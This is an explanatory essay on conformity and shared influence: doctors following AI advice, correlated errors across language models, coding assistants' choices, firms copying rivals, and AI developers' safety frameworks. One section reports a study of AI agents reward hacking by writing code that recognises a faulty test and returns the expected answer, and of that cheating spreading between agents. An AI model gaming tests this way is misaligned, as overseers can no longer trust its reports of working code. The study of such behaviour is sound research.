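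This looks like informational influence, because physicians changed their minds when they thought they had found evidence. But Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, so a physician who was already starting to agree with the AI may have read its sources more generously. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises several medical trials, reports that in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, showing clinicians a visual explanation did not undo the harm from biased AI advice. Reasons and sources can make bad advice more convincing as well as helping doctors to recognise good advice.

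People can rely too much on AI advice and still benefit greatly from it on average. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians accepted the AI's advice in 64 per cent of cases where only the AI was right, and gave up their own answer in 35 per cent of cases where only the physician was right. At those rates, advice raises average accuracy if the AI is right in more than about 36 per cent of the cases where only one of them is right (0.354 / (0.643 + 0.354)). In the experiment, the AI was right in 78 per cent of those cases.

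The physicians also lost many correct answers by trusting the AI too little. They rejected correct advice 61 times after starting with a wrong answer, but gave up a correct answer for wrong advice only 17 times. *AI Consilium* mentions a 2026 trial with a similar problem, in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses but doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of AI in general could therefore leave them with fewer correct answers, unless it also helps them tell good advice from bad.

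## Is agreement among AI systems independent evidence?

Someone who doubts one AI system's advice can ask several others, and people switch more readily to an answer that every AI adviser gives. Whether they should depends on whether the advisers make the same mistakes. If the advisers err independently, the others usually outvote one that is wrong, just as the majority of five shared hospital trials was right about 84 per cent of the time when each trial was right 70 per cent of the time. If five equally reliable advisers all make the same mistakes, their majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, no more often than a single adviser.

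Real panels fall between these extremes. The correlation between two advisers' errors, written ρ, is 0 if one adviser's errors don't help predict the other's and 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions. Suppose two advisers are each wrong 30 per cent of the time. If ρ is 0, both are wrong on 9 per cent of questions. If ρ is 0.6, both are wrong on 21.6 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7), so when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 72 per cent of the time.

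### How many advisers is a panel worth?

The effective number of independent advisers in a panel of n is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging n independent estimates divides their variance, a measure of how widely the errors spread, by n. Correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because each estimate shares some of its error with the n − 1 others. The effective number is how many independent estimates would give an equally precise average.

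Five advisers with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because no number of them can be worth more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The result was similar in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), where five language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, classified software packages and their combined answers were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations.

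### How often do models err together?

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models on true and false statements and compared the models in pairs. Other studies have measured groups larger than two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Two other papers tested repeated answers from a single model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used rough numerical estimates, and *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) used forecasts.

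| Advisers | Error correlation | Effective number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 0.25 | 1.6 | Gorbett and colleagues |
| Nine different models | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.65 | *Shared Item-Level Error* |
| Three different models | 0.77 | 1.2 | Spiro |
| Ten copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 | *Preference Optimization* |
| 30 answers from one model | about 0.9 | 1.1 | *Shared Item-Level Error* |

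The effective numbers for Gorbett and colleagues and for Spiro come from putting their correlations into the formula. The tasks differ too much to rank the results, but every panel was equivalent to far fewer independent members than it had. People are more independent of one another. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, and Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

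Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it would have been if the models had erred independently. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1 per cent of those unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected from independent errors. "Wrong" here means different from the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be defensible readings that the models shared.

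Errors can also coincide because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli allowed for this by grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained at most about a third of the gap in accuracy between the panel and an independent one. But questions that are easy for people may be hard for models, so the true share could be larger.

A majority vote can do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. A user who doesn't know which model is best may be better off with the vote than with a model picked at random.

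The formula does not account for how often every member of a panel is wrong at once, which can differ between panels with the same average correlation. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No vote among the models could have produced the right answer to any of these problems, though there were only 17, so the size of the excess is uncertain.

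### Why do models share mistakes?

Developers train their models on much the same text from the web. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that models from four families misjudged the same features of 300 writing systems, in the same direction, and attributes this to their shared training text. But Spiro points out that leading models also share a basic design and a training method in which people rate their answers. Any of the three could cause the shared errors, and Spiro could not separate their effects with the data.

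Models can also learn from one another. A developer may train a new model on an older one's answers, and the web now contains a great deal of AI-written text, so one model's mistakes can end up in another's training data. This might explain an odd result in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

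Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If models chose among the wrong options at random, they would agree 33 per cent of the time, but this baseline is too low because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that panels of models may not become more independent as the models improve.

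Combining models from different families is a weak safeguard against shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the models. How often two models are wrong together also depends on how often each is wrong, so a checker from a different family may be no improvement if it is less accurate.

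Measuring how differently models behave can help people choose better panels of models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether pairs of models shared patterns in their answers by checking whether a computer could compress the answers more efficiently together than apart. Five-model panels with few shared patterns gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other panels of similar ability.

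### What do coding assistants choose?

Programming is a good field for testing whether shared advice makes people more alike, because programmers use AI heavily and much of their work is public. A programmer who asks for a web page or a database often lets the assistant choose the language and the libraries (packages of ready-made code).

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight older models in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*. The models often used popular libraries such as NumPy where the reference solution did not. In new projects that needed high performance, they used Python in 58 per cent of cases, though it is usually a poor choice for such work, and never used Rust, which is faster. The small number of libraries the models used is weaker evidence. Each used only 32 to 39 over hundreds of tasks, which Twist and colleagues thought was a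 bad sign, but the reference solutions used only 34.

Newer assistants also consistently choose certain tools. According to *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a report aimed at companies that sell programming tools, Anthropic's Fable chose Stripe every time it named a payment service. But in 13 of 20 categories, its most common choice changed with the other technology in the project, and overall it most often chose to write its own code.

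Some assistants are biased towards their maker's products. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) compared ten models whose providers have ties to a cloud or software business with three whose providers have none. Six of the ten chose the affiliated services significantly more often, by up to 18.8 percentage points. The largest gap rose to 39.2 points when models worked as agents, building several files on their own. This bias would make the choices of people who use the same assistant more alike, and the choices of people who use rival assistants more different.

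### Have programmers' choices narrowed?

The best evidence of narrowing concerns small details. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) analysed 61,565 programs submitted to contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Many programs contain a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable. Programmers have long liked to use 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42 per cent when ChatGPT appeared to 91.9 per cent in May 2026.

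The wording of the programs also became more alike, for example in variable names and the commands for loading data. But Burtch found no significant narrowing over time in the contestants' overall approaches. He attributes this to people telling the assistant which method they want and leaving the details to it. Kaggle results may understate the problem, since contestants win by finding something their rivals have missed. In contests with more signs of AI use, approaches were slightly more alike on one of his two measures.

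Other evidence points towards more variety. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, compared the same American programmers at different times up to the end of 2024. When AI wrote about 30 per cent of their code, they tried 2.2 per cent more new libraries and 3.5 per cent more new combinations of libraries. AI may not have caused the increase, because the study was not an experiment and a programmer starting an unfamiliar project might turn to both AI and new libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) counted 3,988 outside libraries in 26,760 code changes by AI agents, but the agents added a new library to a project in only 1.3 per cent of changes, so most of that variety probably reflects what people had chosen earlier.

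The larger fear is that AI will entrench whatever is already popular. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) argues that learners will favour the languages that assistants handle best. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (Bao, Lin and Shen, 2025) found that the quality of AI-written code differed by up to 84 per cent between libraries that do similar jobs. That gives programmers a reason to switch libraries, but the study did not show that they do.

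Twist and colleagues add that models trained on AI-written code could reinforce their existing preferences, but this is also a conjecture. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* credits AI with helping TypeScript become the site's most-used language in August 2025. The timing alone is weak evidence of AI's influence, and one of the languages TypeScript overtook was Python, which the assistants used most in Twist and colleagues' tests.

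### When AI agents join the group

AI systems can also be members of a group. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, formed groups of 24 and varied how many members were AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, members described the same abstract shape to a randomly chosen partner, then saw the partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. The table shows how similar the whole group's descriptions were at the end, relative to an all-human group.

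| Share of AI agents | Strength of consensus |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | about 4% higher |

The group with only three agents settled on the kind of description people prefer, with words like "rabbit" and "sit". When agents made up 33 or 50 per cent of the group, neither the people nor the agents fully adapted to the other. The group with 75 per cent agents also reached agreement, but on the agents' style of description, with words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". People in that group were less satisfied with the final description than people in the group with three agents.

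The agents were influential partly because they were all copies of one model. This made their descriptions much more alike than people's before anyone had interacted. The agents also changed their wording less from round to round than people did. To a person meeting one partner after another, this would have looked like an emerging norm, though the agents had not needed to persuade each other.

The percentages are not general thresholds. When Chen and colleagues used a weaker model at 33 per cent, the consensus was about as strong as with three agents. The 75 per cent group contained only six people, and the game rewarded agreement on a question with no right answer.

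### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also copy one another's misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tricks to pass it, such as code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could fail the test or report the fault. Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone.

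Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Teammates were copies of one model working on the same problem, so some of this gap could arise because certain problems tempt every copy to cheat. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent, so the example itself had a large effect. The starting rate was high because many agents cheated after simply being told that code would be accepted if it passed the tests.

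Vaid then placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. None of the work was labelled "accepted". Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the agents cheated.

This resembles informational influence more than a wish to fit in. The record showed agents a cheat that worked and, when it was marked as accepted, suggested that theirs would be accepted too. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Agents working alone copied a cheat shown as anonymous code about as often as agents copied one from a teammate.

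Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents helped, but mostly before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent for an accepted one.

### One source, millions of users

A chatbot that advises millions of people differs from a crowd of peers because it does not face the choices its users face, and its answers to different users come from the same model. If a thousand programmers ask it which library to use and 900 take its advice, they will look as if they had copied one another, when in fact they all followed the same chatbot. Newspapers and textbooks have always had this effect, but the shared source is harder to see with a chatbot because users get their answers in private and in different words.

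Advice from a common source can make each person in a group more accurate but the group's majority vote less accurate. Suppose 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time. If they err independently, the majority is almost never wrong. If they all copy a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, each person does better, but the majority is wrong one time in ten.

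This has not visibly happened to skilled forecasters. Spiro studied 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models', but no more than one would expect from people learning what was going to happen. The test could easily have missed a small effect. These forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to follow the models.

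Peer influence can still begin once people see the result and, as in a cascade, the size of the crowd can mislead them. Suppose a programmer choosing between two equally plausible libraries sees 900 colleagues using one of them. If the colleagues all relied on the same model, which picks the better library 70 per cent of the time, the programmer should be 70 per cent confident that the library is better, whether nine colleagues use it or 900.

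## Do companies copy one another, and how can copying be proved?

Researchers who study companies also have to distinguish copying from a shared outside influence. Suppose that, within the same year, most banks in a city start using an AI system to answer routine customer enquiries. They may have copied one another, or they may have hired the same consultants or accepted a discount from the same supplier.

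Researchers can hardly plant confederates in boardrooms, as Asch did in classrooms, so economists have looked for events that change one company's behaviour and give its rivals no other reason to change theirs. These studies provide good evidence that companies copy one another's borrowing and social policies, but weaker evidence of why. The same methods could show whether operators adopt AI because their competitors have.

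### Three explanations that fit the same numbers

Manski distinguished three reasons why people in the same group might behave alike. An endogenous effect is a response to what others in the group do, and an exogenous or contextual effect is a response to what they are like. In one of his examples, a teenager's decision to drop out of high school might depend on how many schoolmates drop out (endogenous) or on how rich or poor the schoolmates' families are (exogenous). Correlated effects occur when people behave alike because they share circumstances, such as having the same teachers.

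An imaginary pair of cities shows how hard these are to tell apart. The average bank employs 10 programmers in Northtown and 20 in Southtown. Any of these rules could determine what share of its customer enquiries a bank automates:

- **Copying behaviour:** 1 per cent for each of its own programmers, plus half the average share that banks in its city automate.
- **Responding to characteristics:** 1 per cent for each of its own programmers, plus 1 per cent for each programmer at the average bank in its city, perhaps because it can ask them for help.
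- **Shared circumstances:** 1 per cent for each of its own programmers, plus 10 per cent in Northtown or 20 per cent in Southtown, where a bigger university produces more programmers and also makes AI consultants cheaper.

Under all three rules, the average bank automates 20 per cent of enquiries in Northtown and 40 per cent in Southtown. A bank with 15 programmers automates 25 per cent in Northtown and 35 per cent in Southtown. Since each bank's figure is the same under all three rules, data on more banks would not help identify which rule is true.

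A correlation with the group average is therefore no evidence of copying. If a researcher plots each bank's share against the average for its city, the slope is exactly 1 whatever rule the banks follow, because the banks in a city average out to the city's average. After accounting for each bank's own programmers, the researcher would still find that a bank's share seems to move half as much as the city's average, even if no bank has ever looked at another.

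### The reflection problem in an equation

Manski's linear model combines all these effects:

y = a + βȳ + γx̄ + λx + δs + e

Here y is what one company does, and ȳ is the average for its group. The company's own characteristics are x, the group's average characteristics are x̄, and the circumstances the group shares are s. The constant a is the same for every company, and e covers anything peculiar to this one. β measures the strength of copying, γ the response to others' characteristics, and δ the effect of shared circumstances.

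Averaging the equation over the whole group turns y into ȳ and x into x̄, and e averages out to zero. Solving for ȳ then gives

ȳ = (a + (γ + λ)x̄ + δs) / (1 − β)

The group's average behaviour therefore depends only on its average characteristics and circumstances, so it adds no further information. Substituting this expression into the first equation shows that a company's behaviour changes by (γ + βλ) / (1 − β) for each unit of x̄. In the example λ is 1, so copying alone (β = 0.5, γ = 0) and a response to characteristics alone (β = 0, γ = 1) both give 1. If the shared circumstances vary with x̄ and nobody has measured them, that number also includes their effect.

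Manski called this the reflection problem, because a group's average behaviour reflects the behaviour of its members. He thought it explained why economists who doubted social effects and sociologists who took them for granted had never come to agree, since the available data could not easily prove either side wrong.

The problem is worse when researchers don't know whom each company watches. A bank might compare itself with other banks in its city, with banks of its own size or with its software supplier's other customers. Manski proved that researchers cannot identify the right group from behaviour alone. Even when they know the group, he found, their prospects of measuring its influence are good only if the traits that define the groups are moderately related to the traits that affect behaviour directly. Cohen-Cole (2004), however, argued that the problem disappears in a broader model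 where people care about several groups at once.

### Why it matters which explanation is true

Copying multiplies the effect of any outside change. Suppose a government grant leads every bank to automate another 10 per cent of its enquiries, and each bank also copies half of any change in the average. The first 10 points lead to another 5, which lead to another 2.5, and so on until the total reaches 20. If β is the share of the average change that each bank copies, the social multiplier is 1 / (1 − β), which is 2 in this example. With no copying the grant would add 10 points, and with β at 0.8 it would add 50.

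If only one bank receives a grant, the total is the same but is spread across the group. In a group of five, that bank would end up automating about 11.1 points more and the other four about 2.2 points more each, which again adds up to 20. If the banks were instead responding to one another's characteristics or to shared circumstances, the grant would add 10 points at that bank and nothing at the others. A regulator who mistook either of these for copying would expect twice the true effect.

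### Why would a company copy?

*Why Do Firms Imitate Each Other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts the many theories of business imitation into two groups. In the first, companies follow others that seem to have better information. This informational influence can start an information cascade. In the second, which involves strategic interdependence, companies copy to keep level with their rivals or to soften the competition between them. A company can therefore match a rival even when it believes the rival is making a mistake.

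Managers may also copy to protect their own careers. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes how managers who worry about their reputations imitate other managers' investments and ignore important information of their own. Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that an AI customer service will fail, but all her competitors have bought one. If she buys it and it fails, she has only a 10 per cent chance of losing her job, because everyone made the same mistake. If she refuses and it succeeds, her chance of losing it is 50 per cent. Buying therefore carries a 6 per cent risk of dismissal (0.6 × 0.1) and refusing a 20 per cent risk (0.4 × 0.5), so she buys the service even though she expects it to fail.

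Scharfstein and Stein's explanation assumed that able managers tend to receive similar information, so agreeing with others makes a manager look able. In a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that the model almost always produces herding even without this assumption. Reputational herding may therefore occur under a wider range of conditions than the original argument suggested. It is a form of normative influence, because managers follow others so as not to harm their reputations by standing out.

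Sociologists have looked more at pressures from outside the company. In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field grow more alike as they try to change. *The iron cage revisited*, in a later reprint (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), lists three processes behind this. Coercive pressure comes from those with power over an organisation, such as governments and funders. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to imitate others, especially when they are uncertain. Normative pressure comes from the professions, as people with the same training move between employers. "Normative" here refers to professional standards, which is narrower than the general wish for acceptance meant by "normative influence".

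Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, recounts how DiMaggio and Powell observed these pressures at WNET, a public television station in New York. The Reagan administration had cut the government funding that WNET relied on, so the station was under pressure not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants advised it to replace its many small, independent departments with a more top-down structure, and it came to look like any other broadcaster. Much of this would have happened even if WNET had ignored other stations. A funder that makes the same demand of every organization, or a consultant who gives them all the same advice, is a common cause that can make them alike without any copying. Of the three pressures, only the mimetic one is clearly a peer effect.

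Competition can also make companies less alike. *Competition or Imitation?*, by Barnett, Xiao and Zhou, contrasts DiMaggio and Powell's theory with an ecological one in which organisations diverge because they compete. If half the banks in a city copied a rival's chatbot and the other half advertised human staff instead, the average response could be zero even though every bank had reacted.

Similar products alone do not show whether companies copy one another, or why. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* reports that Japanese drinks companies often launch new soft drinks at about the same time and duplicate one another's ranges, far more than American companies do. They could be copying to limit rivalry or to save the cost of market research. The launches could also coincide because of a hot summer, without any copying.

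### Borrowing because rivals borrow

Companies can raise money by borrowing or selling shares, and those in the same industry tend to use a similar mix of the two. A 1984 study attributed 54 per cent of the variation in companies' debt to their industry. This is the kind of correlation Manski warned about. Companies in an industry also share customers, technology and risks, so they could make similar choices without copying one another.

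Leary and Roberts (2014), in *Do Peer Firms Affect Corporate Financial Policy?*, therefore looked for events that changed a rival's borrowing but gave the company no other reason to change its own. Chief executives' accidental deaths and natural disasters are of limited use for this because they are rare and can directly affect other companies in the industry. The 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, for instance, hurt BP but also changed the regulatory outlook for the whole industry.

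Leary and Roberts used share prices instead. Companies tend to sell shares and reduce their debt after their share price rises. Leary and Roberts estimated how each company's shares usually moved with the stock market and with the rest of its industry, then subtracted those movements. The remainder should reflect news about that company alone, such as a successful product. The subtraction reduced the correlation between a company's share returns and its rivals' average from 0.37 to 0.02.

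Their data covered 9,126 American companies between 1965 and 2008, with a median of eight companies in an industry. When news specific to a company's rivals moved their share prices, and with them their debt, the company's own debt moved in the same direction as theirs. An increase of one standard deviation in rivals' average debt, or about 14 per cent of the value of their assets, raised a company's debt by about 10 percentage points. None of the company's own characteristics in the analysis, including its size and profitability, had as large an effect.

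This result rests on an estimate of 0.73 for β, which would make the multiplier about 3.7 for a change that affects a whole industry. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.43 to 1.02. The multiplier would be about 1.8 at the low end, while at the high end each round of copying would be larger than the last, which cannot be true of real companies.

Leary and Roberts also calculated how much rivals' reactions would magnify a change that began at one company. They estimated that these reactions would add 71 per cent to the effect on that company in an industry of three companies and 8 per cent in an industry of 26, because each company has more influence in a small group. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero.

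#### Could the share prices hide a common cause?

The method fails if some industry-wide news remains in the share prices after the subtraction. To check, Leary and Roberts used news about rivals' customers. Suppose two companies make packaging, and one sells to a supermarket chain that the other has never dealt with. If the chain's share price falls, the first company may change its borrowing, but the second has no direct reason to. Companies' debt still responded to news about their rivals' customers. When Leary and Roberts replaced the real customers with randomly chosen companies from the same industries, the typical effect was close to zero, though false positives were more common than they should have been.

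Leary and Roberts also examined whether companies were responding to their rivals' debt or to the good news that had raised the rivals' share prices. When rivals' debt hardly changed, companies' own debt changed by less than one percentage point on average, however much the rivals' share prices had moved. This suggests that companies were responding to their rivals' behaviour, although Leary and Roberts acknowledge that rivals' characteristics might matter only when their behaviour changes too.

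Rivals' share prices had no detectable effect on a company's investment, dividends, or research and development. If the share prices had contained news of opportunities for the whole industry, investment should have responded, so the lack of a response strengthens the case that companies were copying rivals' debt. It does not show that companies ignore one another's research budgets, because rivals may not have changed their own research in response to the news, which would have left nothing to copy.

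#### Who copied whom?

Smaller and less profitable companies responded to the leaders in their industry, but the leaders did not respond to them. This is consistent with weaker companies learning from stronger ones, and with their managers wanting to look competent. Leary and Roberts could not rule out competition as an explanation. Rivals with less debt can start a price war against a heavily indebted company, which gives that company a reason to reduce its debt to their level.

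Copying also appears outside the United States. *When Do Peers Matter?*, by Francis, Hasan and Kostova, applied the same method to 47 countries and found that an increase of one standard deviation in rivals' average debt raised a company's own by about 5 percentage points, half the American figure. Both studies rely on share prices in the same way, so a flaw in the method would affect both.

### Shareholder votes that almost went the other way

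Another way to test for copying is to compare the rivals of companies where a shareholder vote was close, a method called a regression discontinuity design. If 50.1 per cent of shareholders support a proposal at one company and 49.9 per cent support a similar one at another, chance probably decided which proposal passed. The two companies' rivals should be alike in other respects, so a later difference between the two groups of rivals is probably a response to the vote.

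Cao, Liang and Zhan (2019), in *Peer effects of corporate social responsibility*, applied this method to proposals for companies to do more about matters such as pollution or the treatment of employees. In May 2010, for example, a proposal on carbon dioxide emissions failed at the coal company Massey Energy with 45.6 per cent of the vote. Two days later, a proposal to reduce greenhouse gases passed at the electricity company IDACORP with 51.2 per cent. One pair proves nothing, because the rivals of a coal company and an electricity company differ in many ways, but these differences should balance out over many votes.

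In a 2017 draft of the paper, Cao and colleagues examined votes between 1997 and 2011 and 3,452 rivals of the companies that held them. They identified rivals by how similarly companies described their products in annual reports. A ratings firm had scored each company on its treatment of communities, employees and the environment, and on diversity. Combined scores could range from −4 to +4, but most were close to zero.

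Rivals of companies where a proposal narrowly passed scored 0.16 points higher the next year than rivals of companies where one narrowly failed, a difference of about 38 per cent of the standard deviation (0.42). The effect was stronger when the company carried out the proposal and when its products were more like its rivals'. Proposals on other subjects had no such effect. Companies unconnected with the one that voted did not respond, but its business alliance partners responded much as its rivals did.

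Not all of these votes were close. The main estimate used votes up to 15.6 percentage points from the 50 per cent threshold, including proposals with as little as 34.4 per cent support. To allow for this, Cao and colleagues fitted a trend on each side of the threshold and measured the jump between them. The result remained significant when they halved the range, and there was no sign that companies had manipulated votes to land just above the threshold. By comparison, the research on investors' voting in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Peer Effects in Proxy Voting Decisions* (2020) counted only votes within 2.5 points.

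The thousands of rivals also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Only 135 votes fell within the range used for the main estimate, and each company's rivals were all reacting to the same vote, so their responses are not separate tests.

The votes are stronger evidence that companies responded to their rivals than of why they did. In the draft, when a proposal passed at one company, share prices fell at its competitors but rose at its business partners. Cao and colleagues took this as a sign that the competitors were copying others without good information. In the published version, they described it as a strategic response to a competitive threat, because share prices fell most at the companies that would find it hardest to catch up. A design that rules out common causes may still not distinguish between informational influence, normative influence and strategic interdependence.

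### What would prove copying among organisations that adopt AI?

Operators seem likely to copy one another. A bank or hospital can't easily know in advance whether an AI system will be worthwhile, and DiMaggio and Powell expected imitation to be strongest where technology is uncertain. But a wave of adoption in one industry, the most obvious evidence of copying, could have any of the causes in Manski's model. For example, a better or cheaper AI model reaches every operator at about the same time, so it can produce a wave even if operators ignore one another.

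#### Asking managers about pressure

Manski listed three sources of evidence on social effects: experiments, records of what people do, and people's own statements about why they do it. Statements seem to avoid the reflection problem, since a manager can say that competitors influenced the decision. In a survey that Leary and Roberts cite, almost a quarter of finance chiefs called competitors' behaviour an important input to their financial decisions.

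People are poor judges of what influenced them. Participants in Asch's and Cohen's studies underestimated how much others had swayed them. Managers may instead exaggerate others' influence, because they can blame competitive pressure when an expensive project fails.

Even honest survey answers about pressure can mislead researchers who compare them with adoption. In a hypothetical sample of 50 large insurers and 50 small ones, 45 of the large insurers and 10 of the small ones feel pressure from competitors to adopt AI. Large insurers can afford the technology more easily, so 60 per cent of them adopt it, compared with 10 per cent of small insurers, whether or not they feel pressure. A survey would still find that 51 per cent of the insurers under pressure had adopted AI (28 of 55), against 16 per cent of the rest (7 of 45). This gap is due entirely to size, which a researcher could correct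 for, but no researcher could correct for a difference that nobody had measured.

#### Adoption that doesn't pay

Rivalry can lead companies to adopt AI that earns poor returns, so poor returns don't prove that they were following a fashion. Suppose an AI service costs a bank £2 million a year and wins £5 million in annual profit from a competitor that doesn't have one. If only one of two banks adopts it, that bank gains £3 million a year and the other loses £5 million. If both adopt it, no customers move and each bank is £2 million a year worse off.

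Each bank still does better by adopting the service, whatever the other does. If the other bank has it, adopting means losing £2 million instead of £5 million. If the other doesn't, adopting means gaining £3 million instead of nothing. A survey of these banks would show strong pressure, universal adoption and poor returns, even though neither bank misjudged the technology or worried about its image. The results could be the same if managers had bought the service only to protect their reputations.

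#### A better test

The most convincing test would change one operator's decision at random and track how the others respond. A supplier could offer a free year of its AI system to hospitals chosen by lottery, and researchers could then compare the decisions of the winners' rivals with those of the losers' rivals. The Brazilian brokerage's lottery used a similar design to show how much a friend's purchase influenced investors. The researchers would need to decide in advance which hospitals count as peers, because they could not work this out from the results.

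Such a lottery could also help show why hospitals copy one another. Hospitals in distant cities may learn from one another but do not compete for many patients, so if they followed the winners as readily as local hospitals did, competition could not be the main reason. Competition would be a more likely explanation if only local hospitals followed, though people also tend to hear more about what happens nearby.

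Researchers would have to measure how much staff use the system as well as whether the hospital has announced it. Cao and colleagues found that rivals responded most strongly when a company carried out its proposal, but also responded to the vote itself, which was not binding. A hospital may likewise react to a competitor's press release about an AI tool that hardly any of the competitor's doctors use. If it responded with its own announcement, researchers who counted announcements would record two adoptions and a clear case of copying, even though patients' care had not changed at either hospital.

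## Do AI developers' safety rules follow those of their rivals?

AI developers seem to have taken the idea of a safety framework from one another, or from the same advisers, but to have copied much less of the content. Researchers can't randomly assign frameworks to developers, so the evidence comes from comparing the frameworks' dates and wording. The record is unusually good because most versions are public. Most changes to existing promises have since loosened them, though the timing doesn't show that one company's loosening caused another's.

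### How twelve developers came to have a framework

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to add stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, and to pause if it could not add them in time. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the frameworks of the twelve developers that have published one. The table gives the date of each developer's first version.

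| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| 21–22 May 2024 | *AI summit in Seoul* |
| 17 June 2024 | Naver (South Korea) |
| 2 July 2024 | Magic (United States) |
| 3–17 February 2025 | Meta, G42 (United Arab Emirates), Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere (Canada), NVIDIA |

The seven frameworks of February 2025 came out close together because of a shared deadline, although the timing looks like imitation. At Seoul, developers had pledged to publish a framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Six of the seven appeared by the time that summit ended, and NVIDIA's followed six days later. Peer influence may have played a part earlier, if some companies signed the pledge because others were signing.

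Imitation is more plausible for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published before the summit. Anthropic (2026) claimed that its policy encouraged both to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind published eight months after. Anthropic did want other companies to follow, and described the goal on its page about the policy's history as giving them an example to draw on (Anthropic, 2026).

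But developers may also have heard the idea from the same people. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of its rules, worked in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls that he and METR developed the basic idea and pitched it. The British government also published guidance in 2023 on what such rules should contain. A developer that listened to METR or the government could have written a similar framework without looking at Anthropic's.

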